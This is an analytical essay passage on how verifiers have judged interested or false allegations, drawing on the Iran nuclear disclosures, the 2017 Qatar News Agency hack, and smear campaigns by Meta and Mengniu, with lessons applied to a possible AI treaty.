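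Evidence from a visitor to the site settled most of the remaining doubts. Volunteers for OpenStreetMap, a free online map, upload GPS recordings of their journeys. In *Civil Data*, Lewis describes four such recordings from a European contractor, whom he calls SK, entering and leaving the Matiran site on consecutive days. The NCRI had placed the site in a restricted military zone, but SK had driven straight in, and the time stamps showed that he had not stopped for long at any checkpoint. He told Lewis by email that the facility made identity documents and had a steady stream of foreign visitors, and that none of his colleagues had noticed anything odd. Lewis then established through social media that SK worked for the leading maker of machines that print serial numbers. Iran had also taken two foreign delegations to the site, in 2011 and 2013.

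A contractor who visits a printing works can't be sure what is underground, so Lewis concluded only that the site "probably does not house" a centrifuge facility. But separate checks by people with no connection to each other all suggested the same thing. Lewis published the result in *Foreign Policy*, the American government said it did not believe the exiles, and their claim stopped getting attention almost at once.

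It is unclear whether the report was planted. The NCRI may have trusted a source who was mistaken, or who invented the story for money or to discredit the group. Its caption for the photograph was misleading even by its own later account, which is a reason to doubt its good faith, but nobody has shown that its leaders knew the plant did not exist. The evidence supports only the conclusion that an interested party made a false allegation.

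Lewis contrasts the case with a suspected violation in North Korea. In 1998, American satellites saw a large tunnel at Kumchang-ri, and some analysts suspected a secret reactor that would breach a 1994 agreement with Washington. Someone leaked the suspicion to the New York Times before the intelligence agencies had reached a judgment. The Clinton administration reviewed its whole North Korea policy and negotiated for access to the site. Inspectors found that it suited neither a reactor nor a plant for extracting plutonium, and they cleared North Korea of the charge. Although nobody had forged any evidence, the process had taken months, and Clinton ran out of time to negotiate a further agreement on missiles.

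Lewis partly credits open-source work with sparing the Iran talks a similar detour. He may be right, though Kerry's remark about a list suggests that American intelligence agencies had their own view of Matiran. Lewis's work also mattered because people could check it without trusting the government. A government that wants a deal has a motive to dismiss bad news, so its word alone might not have satisfied Congress.

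### How the Agency uses other states' intelligence

The IAEA can't rely on helpful contractors. Many of the claims it receives concern military sites or events long past, and it has few ways to find secrets by itself. Hans Blix, its head in 1992, said it could not inspect "every nook and cranny in a large country". Hibbs recalls that Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, said in 2009 that having its own spies would be contrary to the agency's nature.

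The International Atomic Energy Agency has no spies of its own, so it depends on governments that do. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors routinely check the sites a state declares, but learn about undeclared sites largely from voluntary tips by national intelligence agencies. Before the 1990s, inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, most seriously in Iraq. If the Agency refused tips from states with a stake in the outcome, it would again have trouble finding secret sites.

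Crisis Group quotes Yukiya Amano, the director general from 2009, as saying that the Agency "does not take any information at face value". Its method is clearest with the "alleged studies", a collection of documents that member states had given it. If genuine, they showed Iranian engineers working in 2002 and 2003 on fitting a new spherical payload, apparently a nuclear warhead, into the Shahab 3 missile.

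Iran replied that the evidence it had seen was fabricated. Arms Control Law's *Progress in Iran Nuclear Talks Depends on the Israeli Government Coming Clean* (2014) objects that Iran had not seen much of the other evidence, and cites reports that Israel had once given the Agency false information about Iraq. The Nation's *How US Policy on Iran Came to Be Based on Fabricated Documents* treats the whole weapons programme as a false story. States withhold documents to protect whoever supplied them, but the complaint about secrecy is reasonable, because an innocent government can't expose a forgery it isn't allowed to read.

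The Agency's first test was consistency. In 2011 it found the information "overall, credible", because it came from many independent sources that agreed on the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. But the sources may not have been independent. Intelligence services share material with one another, so the same forgery could arrive from two countries and be mistaken for confirmation. Britain had made a similar mistake in 1924, when the service that supplied the Zinoviev letter also supplied the supposed proof that it was genuine.

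The stronger tests involved Iran itself. In July 2015, on the day the nuclear deal was concluded, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for resolving the old allegations by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations in August, the IAEA replied with questions in September, and meetings and visits followed. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports the results.

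Some of the evidence supports the documents. The missile papers described three workshops that had made model parts. The Agency visited the two still in operation and found that their features and capabilities matched the description. Iran also confirmed much of what the Agency knew about who worked for which organisation, but denied that the organisations had formed a weapons programme. It agreed that a foreign expert who had spent his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme was in Iran from 1996 to 2001, but said he was there to make tiny diamonds. A forger would have needed excellent local knowledge to get all this right, but one in an intelligence service might have had it, so these matches don't rule out a well-informed forgery.

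Other results are ambiguous. The Agency judged one design in the file, a process for making uranium salts, to be technically flawed and worse than what Iran's declared programme already had. The flaws could be a forger's mistakes or the poor work of a small secret team cut off from the main programme. The Agency also found that Iran's published research partly matched the secret studies on computer modelling, including wording and some dimensions. The same scientists may have written both, or a forger may have copied from the journals.

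The Agency's findings did not support Iran's explanations. Iran said it had developed a special detonator to prevent accidents with explosives, and listed five such accidents. The Agency found that their dates did not fit this account and that they had nothing to do with the detonators. Member states had reported a large steel chamber for testing explosives at the Parchin military complex. Iran said the building in question had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives. The Agency took samples there, kept track of who handled them, and found no trace of such chemicals. Satellite images from several sources, one of them commercial, supported the presence of a large cylinder at the site in 2000.

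The Agency first asked for access in February 2012 but got in only in September 2015, and found the cylinder gone. By then Iran had demolished five other structures at the location, scraped the ground and refurbished the building. The Agency said this had seriously undermined its verification work. A government that delays an inspection this long also destroys any evidence that might have cleared it.

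The Agency also corrected its own file, which suggests that it did more than repeat what states told it. It changed the recorded location of one explosives experiment from "the region of" Marivan to a place called Marivan. It decided that one sign of work on neutron sources, which start a chain reaction, was weaker than it had thought. It also withdrew a suspicion about several kilograms of missing uranium because the amount was within the normal margin of error in its accounting.

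The Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003, and that some work continued afterwards. The effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and acquiring certain skills, and the Agency found no credible signs of any such work after 2009. Its board then closed the issue. The Agency judged what had happened and did not certify any particular document as genuine, so it could use a file without vouching for every page.

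### The archive Israel took from Tehran

On 30 April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister and a determined opponent of the deal, went on live television to present an archive that Israeli agents had stolen from a warehouse in Tehran that January. Netanyahu said that the archive, about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs, proved Iran had lied about its weapons programme. Eight days later President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. Trump had threatened in January to leave unless the Europeans agreed to change it, so the archive may have given him an argument for a decision he was already likely to take.

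Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, dismissed the presentation as a rehash of allegations the Agency had already dealt with. This defence didn't depend on the papers being fake, and it was partly right. Most of the material concerned Iran's activities before 2004, which the Agency had outlined in 2015. The material didn't show that Iran was breaking the deal's limits.

The Agency did not say whether the archive was authentic. The day after the presentation, its spokesperson issued a statement (IAEA, 2018) that repeated the Agency's 2015 findings without naming the archive. The statement added that the Agency evaluates all relevant information and does not discuss it in public. This silence protects sources and avoids endorsing one government's campaign, but it also kept the body best qualified to judge the archive out of the public argument in the week when its view mattered most.

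Independent analysts have mostly treated the archive as real. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research organisation in Washington, says Iran created the papers. It studied a Farsi document that apparently shows Iranian officials falsifying a company's records to hide the link between a uranium mine at Gchine and the weapons programme. In 2015 the Agency had found activities at the mine consistent with what Iran had declared. The Institute also uses the archive to argue that Iran carried out far more explosive tests at Parchin than anyone had understood.

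FDD (2019), a monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which had campaigned against the deal, argues that the archive sharply contradicts the Agency's finding that the work never went beyond studies. According to the archive, Iran had planned a production-scale site for bomb components, called Shahid Boroujerdi. The papers do seem to show a more ambitious programme than the Agency described, but plans for a factory are some way short of a bomb, and the Foundation had a stake in the strongest reading. Israel also held the originals and chose which parts outsiders could see, so even authentic papers could mislead if Israel left out ones that pointed the other way.

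Better support came later from inspections. In 2019 inspectors sampled a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, which Netanyahu had named at the United Nations, and found particles of processed uranium. In 2020 they found more at two other undeclared places, including Marivan, the site whose location the IAEA had corrected five years earlier. The particles don't authenticate any particular document, but they are much harder to explain away as forgery than a memo is. But in comments that the IAEA circulated in 2024, Iran said that no authentic documents supported the claim of undeclared locations.

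The archive was genuine, and its credibility also made weaker claims easier to believe. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?* admits that the organisation had not properly vetted a report by two analysts about a site named in the archive. The analysts wrongly suggested that Iran was camouflaging something there, and Fox News had already run the story. The Institute defended their motives by pointing out, correctly, that Iran had been highly deceptive about the same site before.

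### Why sabotage can work

Stephen Stedman, an American political scientist, introduced the term "spoiler" to the study of peace agreements in 1997. He meant leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, interests or worldview, and who use violence to undermine it. He distinguished inside spoilers, who sign an agreement and then cheat, from outside spoilers, who have no part in it. The NCRI and Israel were outside the Iran deal. Neither could vote against it, so they had to persuade people who could.

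In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) asked why such violence wrecks some peace processes but not others. In their model, two moderate sides are trying to make peace, and extremists on one side want the talks to fail. Each moderate side is unsure whether the other means to keep its promises, and the extremists can add to that doubt, though they can't settle the question.

Sabotage of peace talks works best against the partner who seems most able to deliver peace. Suppose that extremists bomb a city during the talks. The people there know that the moderates on the other side did not plant the bomb, but they want to know why the moderates failed to prevent it. If they think the moderates are weak, they learn little about the moderates' sincerity, because even an honest partner might have been unable to stop the attack. If they think the moderates were strong enough to stop it, they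 may conclude that the moderates chose not to. They then trust the moderates less and may turn against the agreement.

Kydd and Walter illustrate the argument with only the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The bombings of February and March 1996 fit it well. Yasser Arafat had just won a Palestinian election by a huge margin, so he looked able to control the militants. Shimon Peres, the Israeli prime minister who had staked his career on the peace process, lost his own election in May. But one conflict can't show that the mechanism is general, and Peres's narrow defeat had other causes. Their later paper, *The Strategies of Terrorism*, lists spoiling among five strategies that terrorists use. It gives the example of the radicals who seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, days after Iran's moderate prime minister had met the US national security adviser.

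A false report of a violation exploits the same doubt about a state's intentions. Kerry's negotiators did not know whether Iran intended to honour a deal, and a centrifuge hall under Tehran would have shown that it did not. Nobody could have believed that amateurs had dug an enrichment plant on a military site in the capital without the state's knowledge. A tightly run state can't easily blame a rogue group, so a false accusation against it does more damage if people believe it. A government that watches its technology companies closely would have the same difficulty if it were falsely accused of having an undeclared data centre.

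Otherwise the two cases differ, mostly to the faker's disadvantage. Nobody disputes that a bomb went off, only what it shows about the partner. A false report describes an event that never happened, so a good investigation can cancel its effect and perhaps discredit the accuser too. In the model, moderates who try harder can prevent attacks. Iran had no way to prevent a press conference in Washington, so an accusation alone was no evidence of whether Iran was sincere.

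False reports are in one respect more dangerous than bombings, because bombers risk their lives and may disgust their own supporters, while an accuser risks little more than embarrassment. Axelrod (2022), in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, sees a similar danger in cyber attacks, where victims often can't tell who is responsible and third parties can restart a conflict that both sides want to end. He also warns that people under time pressure read ambiguous information as proof of hostility. His example is the reported second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, which probably never happened but helped to justify the American escalation in Vietnam.

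The model also omits Israel's attempt in 2018 to end the nuclear deal by publicizing largely accurate information from Iran's nuclear archive. A verifier who treated spoilers as liars would have rejected the best evidence anyone had of Iran's past nuclear work.

### What a good record and a suspicious date are worth

The NCRI's success in 2002 showed that someone behind the group had real access to Iran's programme. That was a good reason to look into its later claims, as Hibbs and Sherman both said. But it could not show that the same person was behind the 2015 claim, because the group never named its sources. When a group passes on information from several sources, perhaps including foreign intelligence services, one source's accuracy does not show that the others are reliable. A faker would also rather plant a story with a group that has been right before than with one that has no record.

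A verifier that hears regularly from the same intermediary could at least keep a complete record of how accurate the intermediary's reports were. Politicians who vouched for the NCRI in 2015 cited Natanz and said less about Damavand. An AI treaty body would have no such record for an anonymous employee who writes to it once.

The dates of the disclosures do little to show whether they were true. The exiles announced Damavand soon after Rouhani's election, Lavizan-3 before a negotiating deadline, and another alleged weapons site in April 2017, when Trump's White House was reviewing the deal, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Israel showed its archive days before Trump's decision. Opponents of an agreement publish when they expect an audience, whether or not they have the facts. The timing was as convenient for the false claim in 2015 as for the largely true one in 2018.

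Delay is more informative, because the accuser can explain it. The NCRI said it had been collecting information on Lavizan-3 for several years, yet it went public five weeks before a deadline. Israel held its files for three months, which is not long for translating tens of thousands of pages. A verifier can ask an accuser what it knew at each date and whom it told, and an honest accuser should have records that explain the delay.

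## False statements on Qatar's state news agency, 2017

In May 2017 somebody published invented remarks by the ruler of Qatar on the website of Qatar's own state news agency. Using the official website avoided the problem of showing that the remarks were authentic. The Zinoviev letter had reached London without an original, and Israel had to convince other governments that its archive really came from Tehran. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) already opposed Qatar's ruler, and their media treated the remarks as real even after Qatar denied them. Within two weeks four Arab states had broken off relations with Qatar.

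### An old quarrel

Qatar belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six monarchies, but its foreign policy has often differed from that of the other members. It shares the world's largest gas field with Iran, Saudi Arabia's main rival, and it supported the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE regards as a threat.

Qatar's neighbours later told the International Court of Justice that in the Riyadh Agreements of 2013 and 2014 it had "committed to cease supporting, financing or harbouring" groups that endangered national security. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain withdrew their ambassadors in 2014 and sent them back months later. al-bab (2017), a blog on Arab politics, quotes the analyst James Dorsey as saying that Qatar's policies changed little, if at all.

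On 20 and 21 May 2017 Donald Trump met Gulf and other Muslim leaders at a summit in Riyadh that presented Iran as the main source of the region's troubles. If the emir of Qatar praised Iran a few days later, it would look as if he was defying the summit and did not intend to keep the earlier promise.

### From the break-in to the blockade

Qatar's interior ministry described the intrusion at a press conference on 20 July, according to the Qatari newspaper Gulf Times. Hackers began scanning the Qatar News Agency's site for weaknesses on 19 April and installed malicious software on 22 April. By 28 April they had the passwords of all the agency's staff. They logged in again on 20 May for what the ministry called final preparations.

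Shortly after midnight on 24 May the site carried a report of a speech that the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, had supposedly given at a military graduation ceremony. In June the ministry gave the time as 00:13, and in July as 00:01. In the report he saw "no wisdom in harbouring hostility towards Iran", defended Hamas and the Muslim Brotherhood, and suggested that Trump might not last long in office. There was also a less plausible report that Qatar was withdrawing its ambassadors from five Arab states, according to al-bab's *Gulf rumpus as Qatar says report of emir's speech was faked* (2017).

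Qatari officials say they sent alerts within 45 minutes. Reuters (2017) reported that day that the government's communications office blamed "an unknown entity" and promised an investigation. The interior ministry says it contained the attack by 3 a.m. and had full control of the site and its social media accounts by 7 p.m.

Saudi and Emirati media kept using the remarks anyway. Between Wednesday and Sunday, al-bab counted at least ten articles about the emir or the speech on the website of Al Arabiya, a Saudi-owned broadcaster. Sky News Arabia, which is based in the UAE, invited people to watch the speech, then showed footage of the ceremony in which the emir never spoke. Al Arabiya and the Emirati paper Gulf News posted short agency reports of Qatar's complaint, but these soon disappeared from their sites. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also blocked Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded news network,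 and other Qatari outlets.

On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar. The three Gulf states ordered Qatari citizens to leave, and Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border. The four countries then made 13 demands, including that Qatar shut down Al Jazeera. Qatar refused, and the dispute lasted until January 2021.

### Who was responsible

In early June CNN, citing unnamed American officials, suggested that Russian hackers might have planted the story. al-bab's *Robots and Russians* (2017) gave two reasons for caution: CNN had mentioned intelligence but no evidence from the news agency's computers, and accusing Russia would have fewer consequences than accusing Qatar's neighbours. Within a week Akın Ünver, a scholar of international relations, described the Russian link as an FBI finding in *Can Fake News Lead to War?* (2017), although al-bab had noted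 that nobody knew whether the FBI was the source.

The FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency had sent investigators to help Qatar, according to Qatari officials. Qatar's interior ministry thanked both agencies in its *Statement on Piracy Crime on Qatar News Agency Website* (2017), which confirmed the hacking on 7 June. Both declined to comment when the news site Quartz asked them later that year, so the public heard about their work mainly from Qatar.

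On 16 July the Washington Post reported that, according to US intelligence officials, newly analysed information confirmed that on 23 May senior members of the Emirati government had discussed the planned hack and how to carry it out. The officials did not know whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or paid someone else, or whether other states had taken part. The article, which The Independent reprinted as *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, quotes the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, who called the story false and said that the UAE "had no role whatsoever in the alleged hacking". DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017) reports that the Emirati minister Anwar Gargash also denied it in London on 17 July.

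The Post's sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the agencies could examine the intelligence they described. Qatar's own evidence is more specific. In October its officials showed Quartz the records of traffic to the news agency's site, and the Qatar Tribune reprinted Quartz's article. According to these records, users at two internet addresses in the UAE refreshed the home page dozens of times from about 11 p.m. on 23 May, before the false story appeared. Someone using a phone in the UAE was the first to open the story and returned to it more than 40 times in the next half hour.

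If the records are genuine, somebody using those addresses knew the story was coming. The records do not show whom that person worked for, and Ünver points out that hackers can disguise their location. Qatar also kept the records itself and had a strong motive to blame the UAE. But Quartz found two Western officials who broadly supported the Post's account, so it is unlikely that Qatar invented the accusation entirely. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, lists the UAE as the suspected sponsor, but its entry relies on the Post and so adds no independent evidence.

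In August Qatar's attorney general said that Turkey had detained five suspects, according to Reuters' *Qatar says five suspects in news agency hacking detained in Turkey* (2017). A year after the hack, an Al Jazeera documentary attributed the larger role in it to Saudi Arabia. Its makers said that an Emirati front company in Azerbaijan had hired three Turkish firms to look for weaknesses in the agency's site, on the pretence of offering security services. They said the company obtained the information in 2016 and passed it to a hacking team in a Saudi ministry in Riyadh (The New Arab's *Saudi-based agents hacked Qatar state news website, documentary reveals* (2018)).

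This version could explain why the Post's sources were unsure who had done the hacking. It fits less well with the interior ministry's account, in which the hackers were still scanning for weaknesses in April 2017. The case for a Saudi hacking team also depends on one source, Al Jazeera, which is funded by Qatar and so has a stake in the dispute. The case against the UAE is fairly strong, but too little of the evidence is public for it to be conclusive.

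### Invented words in a real channel

Most forgers have to imitate the source they want people to trust. In July 2017, during the same dispute, Reuters reported that six Arab states had written to FIFA, football's governing body, asking it to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar. The story came from a website built to look like The Local, a real Swiss news site. al-bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* notes that the fake site was newly registered in Hawaii, so a quick check of its origin would have exposed it. FIFA denied receiving any such letter, and Reuters withdrew the story.

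A similar check on the emir's remarks would have given the wrong answer, because they were on the official site. With the stolen passwords, the intruders could post stories through the agency's editorial system just as its journalists did. Provenance checks usually establish that a document came from a particular office and then assume that the office's staff wrote it, which may be wrong if an intruder has a valid login.

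The story also appeared on the agency's genuine social media accounts, and Qatari television showed the ceremony with subtitles and a commentary that described the speech. All of this came from one false page, but it looked like confirmation, and Al Arabiya offered it as proof that nobody had hacked the site. Al-bab's *Qatar's hacking claim* (2017) pointed out that the television report merely repeated the agency's story, and that staff could have copied it to social media in good faith. The interior ministry later said that the hackers had taken over those accounts too.

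A private hacker might have managed the break-in, since Quartz describes the site as poorly secured. Qatari officials said that such a professional operation needed "state resources", but this argument is weak because the accused state may have hired criminals. A state's main advantages came before and after the break-in. It could keep hackers inside a network for a month without needing to profit from it, and wait for a politically useful date. A friendly press could then repeat the story, and the government could block outlets that contradicted it.

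People exposed the fake by checking what had happened at the ceremony rather than by examining the document. Guests said that the emir had made no speech, and none of the broadcast footage showed him speaking. al-bab at first wrote that it was hard to be sure, but within days it concluded that the story was fabricated, more than a week before the interior ministry published any technical findings. Likewise, if a verifier received a false report from a real engineer's account, the sender's address would prove very little, and the verifier would have to find out whether the training run had taken place.

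### Why a fast and correct denial did not help

The remarks attributed to the emir were close to what people already thought Qatar believed. An editorial in the Emirati newspaper The National said that Qatar's protests would carry more weight if the reported comments had "deviated wildly from his country's stated policies and world view". al-bab observed that this left Qatar denying that it had said things it actually thought. Qatar denied that the emir had made the speech, but his critics cared more about Qatar's policies, which the denial did not change.

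Outsiders can also seldom tell a true claim of hacking from a false one, and politicians often blame hackers for embarrassing statements. In *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends* (2019), Marc Owen Jones, who teaches at a university in Qatar, accepts that analysts outside the country understandably found the hacking story improbable. At first Qatar named no culprit and showed no evidence, and its news agency's site stayed offline for days. Qatar issued its denial in 45 minutes, but the interior ministry's first findings came out two weeks later, on 7 June, two days after the break in relations.

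The Qatari government said that media everywhere except the UAE and Saudi Arabia promptly acknowledged the correction (*Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*), which slightly oversimplifies the coverage. Egypt Today's *Outrage at Qatari Emir over alleged conspiratorial statement* (2017) reported the denial, but under a headline about the outrage. Still, the correction failed most completely in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whose governments had the most influence over what people could read.

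Ünver argues that authoritarian states are especially vulnerable to fake news because they suppress the independent reporters who could check it, and because their leaders take insults personally. This may explain why the public in those countries believed the story. It explains the governments' behaviour less well, since the Emirati government would have known the speech was false if the Post's account is right. Ünver himself thought the intention to escalate already existed.

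Jones looked on Twitter for groups of automated accounts created at about the same time. In a sample of about 33,000 tweets from late May, he identified 234 accounts that dated from April and had profiles attacking Qatar's ruling family or government. A hashtag calling Qatar the bankroller of terror was trending on 21 May, three days before the false speech. The accounts show that someone had planned a campaign against Qatar, but they do not prove that the planners knew about the hack.

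Qatar's government makes a similar argument about Washington. It counted 13 hostile opinion articles in six weeks. On 23 May the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which also campaigned against the Iran deal, held a conference in Washington on Qatar and the Muslim Brotherhood. This is weaker evidence of a plot, because lobbyists with a long-standing grievance would have written the same articles without knowing of any hack.

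Jones distinguishes a pretext that a government orchestrates from one that arises at a convenient moment. The distinction mattered little for Qatar, because under either kind its neighbours would not have changed their minds even if they had believed its denial. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017) justified the break on 5 June by accusing Qatar of funding and hosting terrorist groups, and of violating both the Riyadh Agreement and the statement from the May summit. Disproving the speech would not have answered any of these charges.

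Trump was the one outsider whose opinion might have stopped the blockade, and Quartz suggests that the fake speech was aimed at him. The day after the blockade began, he took indirect credit for it on Twitter, writing that leaders in Riyadh had pointed to Qatar when they discussed the funding of extremism. He may therefore have been convinced without the fake speech. His secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, and defence secretary, Jim Mattis, called for negotiations.

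The discovery of the hack also did little harm to those who benefited from it. *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020), a study of four hack-and-leak operations in American politics, found that discovery of a hack often turns the scandal against the hacker. One of the four involved emails from Otaiba's account, which began to circulate on 2 June 2017, perhaps in reprisal for the attack on Qatar's news agency. But the hacker suffers only if someone influential condemns the hack. In October 2017 Andrew Bowen of the American Enterprise Institute told Quartz that he had not seen any American official do so.

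### Differences from a treaty report

The false story was a supposed admission by the accused ruler, so there was no self-described insider whose job or motives anyone could check. Qatar could answer it with testimony from people who had attended the ceremony. Few employers accused of secret AI work could show so easily that the work had not happened.

The governments that acted on the fake were already hostile to Qatar, and one of them may have ordered it. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence of whether a planted report would deceive a neutral verifier. It is better evidence of what could happen under a treaty that lets one state judge the evidence and act alone, as Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

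In July 2017 Qatar's Government Communications Office said that the Riyadh Agreement let any member of the Gulf Cooperation Council file a complaint against another, and that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had filed none before the blockade. If they had based a complaint on the speech, they would have had to defend it against the witnesses' accounts and the footage.

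## Companies that accuse their competitors

Saudi Arabia and the UAE wanted to isolate Qatar, and the false speech served that purpose even after it was exposed. A company that accused a competitor under an AI treaty would usually want only an inspection or a freeze at the competitor's data centres while its own work continued. It would have little reason to wreck the treaty, because a collapsed treaty could no longer hold the competitor back.

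### Raising a competitor's costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) formalized this motive in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own product gets no better or cheaper. Suppose two companies each sell an AI service at $10 a unit, and each unit costs them $8. A new rule adds $2 a unit to one company's costs, and that company raises its price to $11 to recover part of the loss. The other company can then charge $11 too, and its profit rises from $2 to $3 a unit.

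The more familiar way to hurt a competitor is predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until the other gives up. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Salop and Scheffman thought raising a competitor's costs worked better because it is more credible, the competitor doesn't have to leave the market, and the gains can come quickly. A complaint to a regulator is also cheap.

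A company gains an advantage by accusing a competitor only if the resulting restriction applies to the competitor and not to itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps everyone's training runs at the same level, so the cap gives no company an advantage over another. But a finding against one company could lead to extra monitoring or the loss of some of its chips, which would help its competitors.

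A company that accuses a competitor would gain less from an inspection than from a freeze on the competitor's training. An inspection mostly imposes fixed costs, such as a week of disruption and a lawyer's bill, and companies seldom raise their prices over costs that don't grow with sales. The accuser might still gain if the inspection delayed the competitor's next model or drove away customers who heard about it. Under a freeze, the competitor would have to keep selling an old model while other companies released new ones.

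The draft treaty gives companies no right to request an inspection, so the accuser would first have to persuade a government to request one. If the competitor were foreign, its government might respond by asking to inspect the accuser. A company that reported a domestic competitor to its own regulator would run much less risk of being inspected in return.

### Meta's campaign against TikTok

Even without a treaty, companies already try to get regulators to act against their competitors. On 30 March 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was paying Targeted Victory, a large Republican consulting firm, to turn Americans against TikTok. Meta had reason to worry about TikTok because its own researchers had found that teenagers spent two to three times as long there as on Instagram, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook paid a GOP consulting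 firm to malign TikTok* (2022), a reprint of the Post's article.

In internal emails that the Post obtained, a director of the firm wrote in February that the public should hear that TikTok was "the real threat" while Meta was only "the current punching bag". Another employee wanted to add that Congress and the state attorneys general were concentrating on the wrong bills. Meta therefore stood to gain from both more regulation of TikTok and less regulation of itself.

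Some of what the firm spread was false. It encouraged local media in four states and Washington to run stories about "devious licks", a school vandalism craze that had supposedly begun on TikTok. A reporter at the podcast network Gimlet found that the rumours had first spread on Facebook. In October 2021 the firm promoted reports of a "Slap a Teacher" challenge on TikTok, but no such challenge existed there, and this rumour had also started on Facebook. The emails mixed these stories with reasonable questions about TikTok's Chinese ownership and its practices.

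Targeted Victory hired dozens of public relations firms around the country, looked for local political reporters who could serve as a "back channel", and helped place opinion articles, especially in important congressional districts. In March 2022 the Denver Post printed a letter the firm had helped arrange from a self-described new parent. The letter supported the Colorado attorney general's decision to join an investigation of TikTok, so a campaign that Meta paid for was encouraging a regulator to pursue Meta's competitor.

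Senator Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok's executives to testify in September 2021, after the "devious licks" stories. He may have acted without help from Targeted Victory. Still, the rumour prompted official questions before many people knew where it came from.

Meta confirmed that it had hired the firm. Its spokesman said that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny in line with their success. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, wrote that key points of the Post's article were "simply false", according to Silicon UK's *Consulting Company Responds Over Facebook ‘Smear’ Report*. The emails do not show whether his staff knew the rumours had begun on Facebook. The campaign was certainly an interested allegation, but calling it a planted report would require evidence that they knew.

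Facebook had run similar campaigns before. In 2011 it hired a public relations firm that tried to plant stories about Google's privacy practices, according to Associated Press' *Meta paid a consulting firm to sling mud at TikTok* (2022). In 2018 it hired another firm to research its critics, including the financier George Soros. Facebook's head of communications took the blame for the 2018 campaign and left the company.

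### The invented mothers of the Yili campaign

People working for the Chinese dairy company Mengniu went further in 2010 and invented witnesses. That July An Yong, who managed a children's milk brand at Mengniu, decided to attack a similar product from Yili, Mengniu's biggest competitor. A deputy manager at the Beijing public relations agency Bosse had her employees carry out the plan. Writers posed as pregnant women or parents on almost 100 internet forums, and popular bloggers joined in, according to the South China Morning Post's *Mengniu smear blitz against Yili ends with jail sentences*. The story reached more than 5,000 messaging groups.

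The posts claimed that Yili put deep-sea fish oil in its milk and that the oil could cause early puberty in children. SHINE's *6 sentenced for plot to defame business rival* reports that the court counted 491 fabricated articles and posts, with more than 2.6 million clicks. The campaign cost 280,000 yuan (about $41,000), according to the Associated Press, which comes to roughly a tenth of a yuan per click. Parents were ready to believe the claims because two years earlier, milk laced with the industrial chemical melamine had sickened hundreds of thousands of Chinese children, and officials blamed it for six deaths.

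The public found out in October, when someone leaked what seemed to be Yili's internal correspondence about a police investigation. *Dairy giant Mengniu in smear scandal* (Chen, 2010) reported that Mengniu at first denied rumours that it had plotted online attacks with a public relations company. Two days later, Mengniu apologised and said that An had acted without its executives' knowledge, hoping to increase his sales bonus.

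That may be true, though the agency was closer to Mengniu than an ordinary supplier. Jin (2010), in *Milk giant's word of mouth campaign turns foul*, reported that Bosse's founder had business cards describing him as assistant to Mengniu's president. The police said there was no "deeper background". An, his assistant and four employees of the agency pleaded guilty. An and the deputy manager received suspended sentences, and the other four went to jail for three to six months.

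Mengniu's explanation suggests that a treaty body could trace a false report to an employee and still not know whether the company was behind it. An employee can have private reasons to smear a competitor, such as a bonus or a promotion, and the employer can blame the employee whether or not it ordered the smear.

A second scare began in August 2010, when parents in three provinces reported that their baby daughters had started to develop breasts after drinking formula from another company, Synutra. The health ministry tested the formula and found no abnormal levels of hormones. Rumours soon spread that Mengniu was behind this story too, though the court case dealt only with Yili. Mengniu denied the accusation, and an analyst at the agriculture ministry told Chen that it made no sense because Synutra was not one of Mengniu's main competitors.

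The parents who complained about Synutra were probably sincere. Someone reading the forums that summer could hardly have told their posts from the invented ones. Laboratory tests can show whether milk is safe, but not who wrote a complaint or why. For that, investigators need evidence of who paid and who gave instructions.

Both campaigns relied on outside agencies. This kept the client's name off the material, but it also let many people know about the plan and left a trail of emails and payments. Nobody has found such a trail for the Zinoviev letter.

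### The claim about DeepSeek's chips

Accusations between AI companies have usually been harder to judge, because the accuser or the accused holds the evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best at a small fraction of the cost. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, offered an explanation on CNBC. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said, according to Fortune (2025). He added that DeepSeek could not talk about the chips because they broke American export controls. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Obviously" on X.

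Wang gave no source. Scale did business with DeepSeek's direct competitors, though it was not one itself, and an accusation of smuggling made DeepSeek's efficiency look less impressive. Wang also called the claim his "understanding", which made it hard to refute or to hold against him later.

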